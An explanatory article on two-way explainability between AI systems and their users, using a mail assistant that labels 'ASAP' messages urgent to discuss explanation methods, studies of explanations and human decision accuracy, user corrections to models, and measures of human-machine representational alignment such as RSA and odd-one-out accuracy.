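# Two-way explainability between an AI system and its user

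## What does two-way explainability mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects definitions that differ in emphasis. Some focus on transparency, others on trust or the reasons behind a decision. In the usual view of XAI, the AI explains itself to the user. In two-way explainability, the user also explains intended meanings to the AI, and both can change as a result. Many authors call this "bidirectional" explainability.

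A mail assistant might mark incoming messages "urgent" because they contain words such as "ASAP", while its user calls a message urgent when somebody is waiting for a reply. People who are waiting often write "ASAP", so the user may not notice the difference for weeks. Then the assistant puts a shop's "Order ASAP!" at the top of the inbox and leaves a colleague's "I'll hold the contract until I hear from you" unmarked at the bottom.

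Suppose the assistant now highlights "ASAP" as its reason. This helps the user understand the two puzzling errors, but the assistant hasn't changed, so it will give the same label to the next email from a shop with the same slogan. The explanation is one-way because the user can read it but cannot use it to change the system. To repair the mismatch, the user has to reply with something like "by urgent I mean that someone is waiting for me", and the assistant has to sort mail differently from then on, not merely store the reply.

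The user's understanding of "urgent" may change as well. While going through the wrongly sorted messages, they might notice a second meaning that they had never put into words: they also want to see tax deadlines at once, even though nobody is waiting for an answer.

### The usual kinds of explanation

Highlighting a word is an example of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is a saliency map, which marks the regions that contributed most. For a loan application, it may be a set of Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a prediction among the applicant's income, age and other details.

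Another approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests. LIME, a widely used method, builds a small model that imitates the complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. For the mail assistant, the small model might be the rule that a message containing "ASAP" is urgent.

Concept-based explanation uses ideas that people already have, such as "mentions a deadline". Typically someone supplies examples with and without the concept, and a small classifier learns to detect it. Researchers can also look inside a network for the parts that respond to particular things, using a method called network dissection. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (2023) distinguishes LIME, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs, from network dissection, which works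 on the model's internal structure.

Any of these could reveal that the assistant relies on "ASAP". None of them gives it the idea of a person waiting.

They would uncover a difference in representation, the internal form in which a person or machine encodes things and the relations between them. A concept is a grouping or distinction that a person or machine uses to sort cases, whether or not it has a name. The assistant attaches the label "urgent" to a concept that English has no exact word for, something like "pushy wording", while the user attaches it to a different concept. The mismatch is hard to spot partly because they use the same word.

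### Four pictures

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something, here the AI, behaves and why. Its counterpart on the machine's side is the user model: the AI's picture, explicit or implicit, of what the user knows, wants and means. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, set these beside the models that each side acts on, which makes four. Kambhampati's notation marks each one with whom it describes and who holds it. In words, and for the mail assistant before any explanation, they look like this:

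| Picture | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| The AI's own model | Words such as "ASAP" make a message urgent |
| The user's own model | A message is urgent when someone is waiting for a reply |
| The user's model of the AI (the mental model) | The assistant can tell who needs an answer |
| The AI's model of the user (the user model) | This user wants messages with "ASAP" first |

The AI cannot read the user's mental model, so in practice it has to estimate that too. Kambhampati gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot with a remote human commander. Both start with the same map. The robot finds the shortest route blocked by debris and takes a longer one. The detour looks pointless to the commander, who still has the old map. The robot could clear the debris and take the expected route, which takes extra effort, or it could report that the short route is blocked. Kambhampati calls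 the latter model reconciliation, which means explaining a plan by correcting only those of the user's beliefs that make the plan look wrong. The robot can pick out the one useful fact only if it has a fair idea of what the commander believes.

In that story, the robot corrects the human because it has the better map. In the mail example, the user corrects the system because the user is the authority on what they mean by "urgent". A general scheme has to allow for correction in both directions.

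Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) come closer to that in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*. They widen the scheme to six types of model by adding the true task, which neither side knows in full, and each side's beliefs about it. They then sort existing research by which model a message changes. The AI's messages can update the user's model of the AI, as most explanations are meant to do, or the user's model of the task, as when a decision aid supplies a fact the user lacked. The user's messages can update the AI's model of the task, through advice, demonstrations or corrections, or its model of the user, for example through answers to the AI's questions. The systems in their review that try to inform the user's model of the task all assume that the AI's model of the user is already accurate, which would not be true of the mail assistant.

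In the direction from AI to user, the user's mental model of the AI has to become accurate enough for the user to anticipate which messages will get the label. In the direction from user to AI, the assistant has to change how it sorts as well as its user model, because it could record that this user cares about people who are waiting and still sort by "ASAP". The user model still matters because another user of the product may want everything that contains "ASAP", and one person's correction should not silently redefine the word for everybody.

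### What a two-way system needs at minimum

For a user's reply to be useful, the system needs a medium that both sides can read and write, a faithful link from that medium to the model, and a way for the user's input to change the model. It also needs a way to check whether each side understood the other.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that people and AI systems should communicate through symbols that already mean something to people, whatever the AI uses internally. They call one alternative, having people learn the machine's internal representations, a poor way to design our future. The other is for both sides to exchange raw images and recordings and point at things in them, which puts an intolerable load on the person once the task gets complicated. The researchers would use symbols alongside such pointing.

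Ordinary sentences are now the obvious candidate for a common vocabulary, since language models handle them well. However, sharing a vocabulary doesn't guarantee that both sides use it to mean the same things. The user and the mail assistant shared the word "urgent" from the start but lacked a common grounding, the tie between a symbol and the things in the data that it picks out. Kambhampati and colleagues ask that the system's grounding approximate the user's, and they expect any learned grounding to be noisy.

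*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more restricted medium. Its system, CoExplain, displays a neural network's reasoning as a decision tree whose rules the user can rewrite. The paper calls ordinary explanations "read-only".

A medium of this kind is useful only if it is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) calls a practical version of this requirement soundness. An explanation is sound if the decision would change when the stated reason stopped being true. If a bank's system refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then provides collateral, the system should no longer refuse. Likewise, deleting "ASAP" from the shop's message should remove the "urgent" label. If the label stays, the user has been disputing a reason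 that wasn't the real one. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn against training systems to give whatever explanations users like, because people can be satisfied with a misleading explanation that fits what they want to hear.

Faithfulness concerns the path from the model to the user. Getting the user's changes back into the model is a separate engineering problem, which *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) identified early. When the explanation is a stand-in model, users adjust the stand-in, and the system must then transfer those adjustments to the original, inscrutable model. Otherwise the assistant itself doesn't change. CoExplain converts the user's rules into an equivalent neural network, which further training can refine. Chen and colleagues also prefer rules to corrections of single cases, since someone who fixes errors one at a time has trouble seeing the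 pattern behind them. Relabelling the shop's message, for example, corrects a single case without showing whether the problem was the shop, the word or the hour of the day.

Users who can change a model can also introduce their own mistakes. Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues asked 14 people at a university to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning to the guideline rules they were offered, although the guideline rules were more accurate. That preference can plainly do harm when the model predicts heart disease, though it is harmless when the user is defining what "urgent" means.

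Checking for understanding is probably the hardest of these requirements to define. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, propose one test for each direction. In the human-to-machine direction, a person's knowledge was intelligible to the machine if the machine uses it to improve its performance. In their example, points in two classes look randomly scattered until a geographer supplies the coastlines. One class turns out to be port cities, and accuracy rises from guesswork to 100%. They also cite drug-design experiments in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 definitions of chemical groups and ring structures. Across 73 datasets, one type of network improved on 71 and another on 63. By their test, the definitions were intelligible to the network in those cases, but the test doesn't establish whether they were intelligible in the others.

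For the other direction, they propose that if a person refutes the machine's explanation, the explanation was intelligible to that person. Accepting an explanation doesn't show whether it was intelligible, because the person may have understood it or may not have read it.

Both tests seem too easy to pass. A person can reject an explanation that they have misread. To address a related problem, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses conversation to help users notice when they draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. For example, a user who sees "ASAP" highlighted might conclude that the assistant ignores the sender, which the highlight does not show. The assistant's performance can also improve without it having learned the user's concept. After the user's correction, it might start sorting by question marks and do better than before, because people who are waiting often ask questions.

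Forward simulation is a stricter test of the person, who has to predict the AI's output on new cases. The user can test the assistant in much the same way, using new messages in which "ASAP", question marks and someone really waiting for a reply don't all occur together.

One can also judge understanding from the exchange itself. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) defines a protocol in which two agents trade predictions and explanations. According to *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024), each message is tagged as ratifying, refuting, revising or rejecting, and the sequence of tags determines whether the exchange was intelligible. A session is two-way intelligible when it is one-way intelligible for each party. The 2023 model calls a system's intelligibility "ultra-strong" only if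 every interaction is intelligible to the human and the system has led the human to revise a position at least once. The tags let one count how often each party changes its answer, but they don't show whether the change was right.

### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the idea are old. In 1959, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could instruct in high-level terms. Expert systems in later decades explained their conclusions, and tutoring programs had to keep track of what a student knew.

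Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, was among the first to point out that human and machine representations might not match. Srinivasan and colleagues retell his favourite case. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. It had computed the right move for every possible position and stored the moves in a table. International Masters, playing the stronger side, could not beat it, and its defence looked bizarre to them. They wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer available was "It's in the table". Michie wanted machines to explain themselves better than that, but according to *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, his scheme covered only communication from machine to human.

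Another approach starts from how people explain things to each other. Kambhampati's four models draw on the psychology of "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues proposed in 2021 that explainer and listener build an explanation together. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) summarises the two mechanisms involved. In monitoring, each party tracks what the other has understood, for instance by asking diagnostic questions. In scaffolding, the explainer adjusts the amount and kind of help accordingly. On this view, the two may discover what needs explaining only as they talk. For example, the mail user begins by asking why one message got a label and realises a few turns later that they need to know what "urgent" means.

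The theory treats the listener as an active party, which two-way explainability needs, but the theory does not require the system to change its decisions. An assistant could monitor and scaffold expertly until the user perfectly understood its reliance on "ASAP", and still sort the mail as before.

Other work focuses on explanations from the user to the system. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) uses the slogan "eXplanations In, eXplanations Out" and holds that a machine's ability to give explanations depends on its ability to receive them, so it has to learn on the job with its intended user. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the assistant could highlight "ASAP" without having received any explanation. It is more plausible for explanations in the user's own terms. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual question of XAI by asking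 what would follow if users explained their decisions to the AI.

The broadest framework comes from Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that researchers have treated alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as one-way and static. An earlier and longer version, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), supports this with a review of 411 papers selected from 34,213. Its framework has two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means helping people to understand and criticise AI systems, work with them and adapt to them. The review found that researchers had largely neglected how people and AI systems keep changing each other over the long term.

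Two-way explainability fits inside that framework but is much narrower. Shen and colleagues consider instructions, intentions and preferences as possible goals of alignment and settle on human values, meaning what people morally ought to do. In the mail example, the problem is the meaning of a word, not a moral disagreement. The 2024 version also limits its analysis to what models output and leaves aside their intermediate representations. This is a serious omission for questions of meaning, because the assistant's output can be perfect while its concept is wrong, as in a week when everyone who is waiting happens to write "ASAP".

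The two subjects overlap, since a system with a skewed concept of harm will not reliably follow a rule against causing it, but they require different evidence. The workshop proposal *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) centres on co-adaptation, in which a person and an AI change in response to each other over repeated interaction, and asks how to judge its effects on communities and whole societies. Whether one user and one assistant have come to apply "urgent" to the same messages is a much smaller question, which a researcher could settle with a single mailbox.

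## Why is explaining the AI to people not enough?

There are four main complaints about explanations that run only from the AI to the user: they often fail to improve people's decisions, readers misunderstand them, one explanation cannot suit every reader, and a user who discovers that the AI's reason is wrong still cannot correct it. Only the last complaint strictly calls for a way to change the AI. Better one-way support might be enough to improve decisions. To address misunderstandings and differences between readers, the system may need information about the reader, but its decisions can stay the same.

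### Explanations and the quality of decisions

Someone who uses an AI's advice to make a decision should follow good advice and reject bad advice, and an explanation is supposed to help them tell which is which. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output or handing the AI a decision that it shouldn't make. For example, a doctor over-relies by accepting a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms.

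In early experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations made more accurate decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not they have understood it.

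Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions. Each condition had around 100 people.

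On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Adding highlights did not change this significantly (88%), and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Poor explanations don't seem to be the whole problem, because highlights a person chose for the reviews were not significantly better than the algorithm's.

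The book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors without help and so learned to rely on the AI less.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggested that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

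The same three researchers have since partly revised this picture in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI still did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. However, their gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the experiments with and without them also differed in other ways, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The gain is also measured against people working without AI, when the relevant comparison is with people who get the same advice without an explanation.

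In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of studies with 7,706 participants, Haag (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly over the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it was feature attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different output. This meta-analysis probably deserves the most weight here because it comes closest to isolating what the explanation adds.

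Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose instead of highlighting words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people make more accurate predictions. In the study, 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income exceeded a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

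GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but they didn't repeat the experiment.

Explaining an AI's advice may make people more willing to accept it when it is wrong. The 2026 paper *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examined cases in which people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In its experiment, 200 participants classified prices with AI advice, and some also saw which features had influenced that advice. The explanations had two opposing effects. The added transparency was directly associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But it also went along with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Because the experiment varied only whether people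 saw explanations, it is less certain that trust and responsibility caused the switching.

If part of the effect comes from trust, the content of an explanation may hardly matter. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for US military settings, cites studies in which explanations risked causing over-reliance even though they gave people no meaningful new information.

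The problem might be that people see the wrong information, which could be fixed without the AI accepting corrections. An experiment at Google DeepMind supports this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Ten groups of workers saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure.

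Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did very well when the verdict was correct, but worse than workers without help when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only the search results with the selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. They helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

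The most useful display left out the AI's reasoning and gave people facts about the claim they were checking, from which they drew their own conclusions. The researchers also had the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to a majority vote of people who saw these facts. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

But in a later round with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than workers without help.

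### How readers misunderstand explanations

An explanation can be correct and still leave its reader with a false belief. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, discuss a model that predicts heart attacks. A counterfactual explanation might tell a patient that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. The patient may mistake this small set of sufficient changes for a ranking and conclude that blood pressure and exercise are the most important factors, when cholesterol actually contributes most.

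A list of cholesterol, blood pressure and exercise in order of contribution can mislead a patient into thinking that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough, although the factors interact. User studies have found that lay people read too much into explanations in this way, inferring the importance of features from counterfactuals that don't contain that information. Xuan and colleagues connect this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a system in more detail than they do.

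Readers also rationalize errors in an AI's explanations. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on AI advice about tutoring, describes earlier findings that when the AI's decision was right but its explanation was flawed, most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the decision. People were more likely to question the AI when a visual and a written explanation contradicted each other.

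The mail user might likewise take the highlighted "ASAP" as a sign that the assistant is looking for people who are waiting. The highlight is accurate, but that interpretation comes from the user's own concept.

One remedy is to warn readers about what an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues consider this impractical, because every explanation leaves out a great deal. They propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other. The patient would see both the ranking and the counterfactual. The two should overlap enough for the reader to connect them, but not so much that the second repeats the first. They express the value of the second explanation as

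IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here X is the first explanation and Y is the second. H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the part it shares with X. The difference is what Y adds. The formula is more a design guide than a precise measurement, since it depends on how one counts information. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their pairs of explanations on users.

If pairing each explanation with a second one works, it would fix many misunderstandings without any reply from the user. But the designer has to foresee those misunderstandings, and nobody can prepare a second explanation for every idea a user might bring. If the AI relies on something people have no concept for, both explanations may miss it. The system could instead ask the user to predict what the AI will do, a test called forward simulation, and then explain the cases the user gets wrong in more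 detail. This requires information from the user, but only the explanation has to change.

Interaction alone doesn't solve the problem. Xuan and colleagues warn that people who explore a model freely may not learn what they need, and that the order in which they see explanations can affect what they conclude.

### Different readers need different explanations

The National Academies report says that AI explanations have tended to be "soliloquies" that recount all of the system's reasoning. They often contain more than the reader wants to know, or reasoning the reader can't understand. The same person may also need different explanations at different times. Someone under time pressure can't absorb a long explanation, but might find it useful while planning or in a review afterwards.

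*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best kind of support depends on the task. It may also depend on experience, since the fact-checking workers stopped benefiting from evidence once they had more practice. Haag found that no type of explanation was reliably better, which could be because the best type varies in this way or because the type makes little difference.

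Some differences in the explanations people need are predictable. A hospital can prepare one explanation for doctors and another for patients, and let people choose a shorter or longer version. This is still one-way explanation, and a hospital should try it first. But two doctors may need different explanations because one of them misunderstands a term, and the system can't tell this from their job titles. It then needs a user model and some evidence from the user to build it on, though its medical predictions can stay the same.

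The idea that explanation is a joint activity is much older than current AI. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) trace it to researchers who in the early 1990s described explanation by intelligent systems as cooperative problem solving. They favour tests in which people explore a system, for instance by looking for bugs, and describe explanation as a dialogue in which both sides adapt. They wrote the review for the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

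One of the teams in that programme, EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), changed its approach for similar reasons. It began with software that answers questions about photographs. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) looks back on three and a half years of the team's work. The team's first explanations were heatmaps, English sentences and lists of features. These helped people estimate the system's general competence, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right.

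The team then wrote a general guide to the system's strengths by hand. They wrote, for instance, that the system was almost always right when the answer was a sport or an animal, and almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. About 200 people predicted the system's success with the guide on screen, and about 200 others did so without it. The guide raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9%. The improvement was statistically significant, but small for a guide based on close study of the system's answers.

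Static explanations worked better for teaching people about birds. Learners who got no explanation of their mistakes later identified 71.09% of birds correctly. Those who saw a heatmap of what had influenced the AI's classification got 74.29%. A third group, who saw which small region of the picture would have to be replaced to turn one species into another, got 78.77%. The form of the explanation mattered a good deal here, but the learners were using it to understand birds and didn't need to correct the AI or even understand it accurately.

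According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, many teams in the DARPA programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations. In response, the EQUAS team made explanations editable and changed the system to act on the edits.

### When the user is right and the AI is wrong

A better explanation cannot help a mail user who already understands that the assistant relies on the word "ASAP" and wants it to use a different reason. That user needs a way to tell the AI which reason to use instead. It is an open question how much is lost when users have no way to do this.

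The harm from explaining in only one direction can be small when a person makes every final decision. In most of the experiments on AI advice, anyone who disagreed with the AI could overrule it. They would have to overrule it again each time it repeated a mistake, but no wrong decision had to follow. The mail assistant, however, sorts messages before the user sees them, so the user can only discover its mistakes afterwards.

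An experiment from the EQUAS project gives some idea of how much human correction can help. A navigation program received written directions through an indoor scene and proposed several routes. Its top-ranked routes scored 60.2% on a measure of how closely they followed the directions. When people chose from the program's top five routes, the score rose to 69.0%. If they had only been able to look at the routes, it would have stayed at 60.2%. Always picking the best of the five would have given 84.6%, so people missed many of the better routes. Their choices also affected only the current journey and did not change how the program would rank the next set of routes.

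Another experiment let people change the model itself. A user and an image detector had to learn to recognise a new type of aircraft from a single picture. The user saw five features and chose one that the detector should count as evidence against the new type. People chose a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice, but their wrong choices did so much damage that the average change in F1 was only 0.006. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed aircraft and false alarms. Ferguson and colleagues report that users with some knowledge of the system seemed to do better than online workers without it.

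In a third case, people's explanations helped the model more. People marked the image regions they considered important for answering questions, for only 6% of the training pictures, and researchers trained a model to rely on those regions. On a test that penalises guessing from common question-and-answer patterns, the model scored 46.73%, compared with 41.17% for existing methods using the same base model. However, the people who marked the images were supplying training data, not disagreeing with a finished system as users. Together, these experiments suggest that human corrections can be valuable, but that giving users a control does not guarantee an improvement.

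In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) argue that static, one-off explanations are a poor match for the ways in which joint work between people and AI breaks down, such as misplaced reliance or decisions that nobody can challenge. They propose a repeated loop in which the system explains, people give feedback, the system updates, and an institution oversees the process. Users, domain experts, auditors and regulators would each get explanations suited to their role. Herrera and colleagues derive these requirements from 50 documented harms, but they describe the paper as a position paper and report no experiment, so whether such a loop reduces any of those harms remains untested.

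It is also unclear how much a user's feedback would affect the AI's decisions. The definition of a co-explainer focuses on systems that adapt their *explanations* to feedback, and the framework allows for sealed models, which the people involved cannot alter. With a sealed model, a user's objection might lead to a better explanation, a log entry or a human review, which are useful but would not stop the model from repeating the mistake.

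### Where one-way explanation is enough

Many people who need an explanation don't need to talk back to the system. The clearest case is a developer looking for a bug, who can change the training data or the code if the highlights show that the mail assistant relies on "ASAP". Ferguson and colleagues place debugging at the first of their three levels of explanation, which aims only to show how the system works. At the second level, an explanation should help users make better choices, so it has to anticipate what they need to know. The user and the system collaborate only at the third level, where the system has to keep track of what both of them know.

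Auditors need to see how a system reaches its decisions, but an audit would be less trustworthy if the auditor could alter the model while examining it. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the real reason for it and someone at the bank who can reverse it. The explanation can be one-way because the applicant can respond through the bank's appeals process. Without that process, even an excellent explanation won't get the applicant a loan unless it names something they can change, such as their collateral.

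One-way explanation is also enough when the AI is right and the user lacks a fact, as with the rescue robot and its commander.

The mail user could report the problem to the developer, who could then stop the assistant from relying on "ASAP". But the developer wouldn't know what to replace it with unless the user explained that too.

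## How can we tell whether a person and an AI represent things alike?

Even if the mail assistant sorts a week's messages correctly, it may be relying on the word "ASAP" rather than on whether someone is waiting. We can investigate further by comparing how the person and the assistant group things, or by testing both on cases where the possible concepts would give different answers.

Comparing how a person and an AI group things measures their representational alignment, the degree to which two representations treat the same things as similar and different. The representations can't be compared directly, because a network encodes a picture as a long list of numbers, and no single number has a counterpart in a person's head or even in another network. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, explain that the usual measures avoid this problem by comparing relations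 within each system, such as whether a bat is closer to a mouse or to a trout.

### Representational similarity analysis

The best-known measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. A researcher chooses a set of items and measures how dissimilar each pair is for the person, for example by asking for ratings. The researcher also feeds each item into the network, records the activity of one layer, and computes the distance between the recordings for each pair. The RSA score is the correlation between the person's dissimilarities and the network's distances.

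A rating from 1 to 7 and a distance between activations are on different scales, so researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A robin, a bat, a mouse and a trout make six pairs. The ranks below are invented for illustration and run from 1 for the most alike pair to 6 for the least.

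| Pair | Person | Machine before correction | Machine after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and mouse | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Robin and bat | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Robin and mouse | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Robin and trout | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mouse and trout | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Bat and trout | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The person puts the two mammals, the bat and the mouse, together and the trout apart from everything else. The machine's closest pair is the robin and the bat, perhaps because both have wings. Its representation also places the mouse close to the trout, perhaps because both are grey in the photographs.

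When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Before correction, the differences are 2, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. After correction, only two neighbouring ranks are swapped. The squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

Six pairs are too few for a real measurement, since random rankings would score 0.54 or higher about one time in seven. The score also depends heavily on the choice of animals. Without the mouse, the uncorrected machine ranks the three remaining pairs in the same order as the person, so ρ is 1. Without the bat, ρ is −0.5.

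Khaous and Wisniewski found the same kind of sensitivity in real data. They compared 27 representations, mostly from speech and audio models, with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages, which can be measured from recordings. They wanted to know how much better pre-trained models matched this arrangement than simple sound features did, and the difference was 0.0545. Switching to a different set of the same number of vowels shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while changing the number of vowels had no measurable effect.

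Their experiment also shows why a score needs reference points. Pre-trained speech and audio models typically scored 0.90, but untrained networks scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. On that scale, a score of 0.54 would be barely higher than an untrained network's.

The researcher also has to choose a layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the layer closest to human behaviour was the last one in every convolutional network tested, but a middle one in vision transformers trained on images with text. Anyone who tries every layer and reports only the best one will make the network look more human than it is, unless they check that layer on new items.

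### Two other measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products, which are large when two lists of numbers are large in the same places. For each system, it puts the inner products of all pairs of items in a table and removes the mean, so that only differences between items count. If K and L are the two resulting tables,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of each table. The score runs from 0 to 1.

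To compute Procrustes distance, a researcher treats the items in each system as a cloud of points, rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the mismatch that remains. Both clouds need the same number of dimensions, so the researcher usually has to compress them first, and the definition doesn't specify by how much. A person's similarity judgements aren't coordinates, so the researcher would also have to estimate a cloud of points from them, whereas RSA can use the judgements as they are.

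These measures can disagree about the same data. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well they group related models, using a score that is higher when models in a family lie closer to each other than to outsiders. RSA scored 0.56 and Procrustes 0.21. This favors RSA for telling networks apart, but it doesn't show which measure best captures agreement with a person. If the person's and the AI's reasoning are both expressed as decision trees, as in CoExplain, one can also compare them by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

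### Odd-one-out judgements

Collecting human similarity judgements is slow because 1,854 objects make about 1.7 million pairs. Many researchers therefore show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and treat the other two as the most similar pair. The largest collection of this kind, THINGS, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects.

A network can do the same task. The researcher uses the network's activations to compute how similar each pair of pictures is, and counts the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's answer. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's answer matches the human one, and random guessing gives 33%.

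The four animals make four triplets. Before correction, the machine matches the person only on robin, bat and trout, where both pick the trout as the odd one out. This 25% agreement is worse than guessing, although the rank correlation is 0.54. After correction, the machine matches the person on all four triplets, although the correlation is 0.94. A score on one measure therefore can't be converted into a score on the other.

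When many people supply the answers, they disagree with each other, so 100% is not a sensible target either. On THINGS, the estimated ceiling is about 67%.

Both kinds of data also simplify how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that human similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric. For example, someone might judge a bat to be very similar to a mouse, but a mouse to be less similar to a bat. A single distance between the two cannot represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

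### Moving a model towards human judgements

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that scaling up models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made them better at naming objects but did not consistently bring them closer to human similarity judgements. A simple linear transformation, trained on people's odd-one-out answers, brought them substantially closer.

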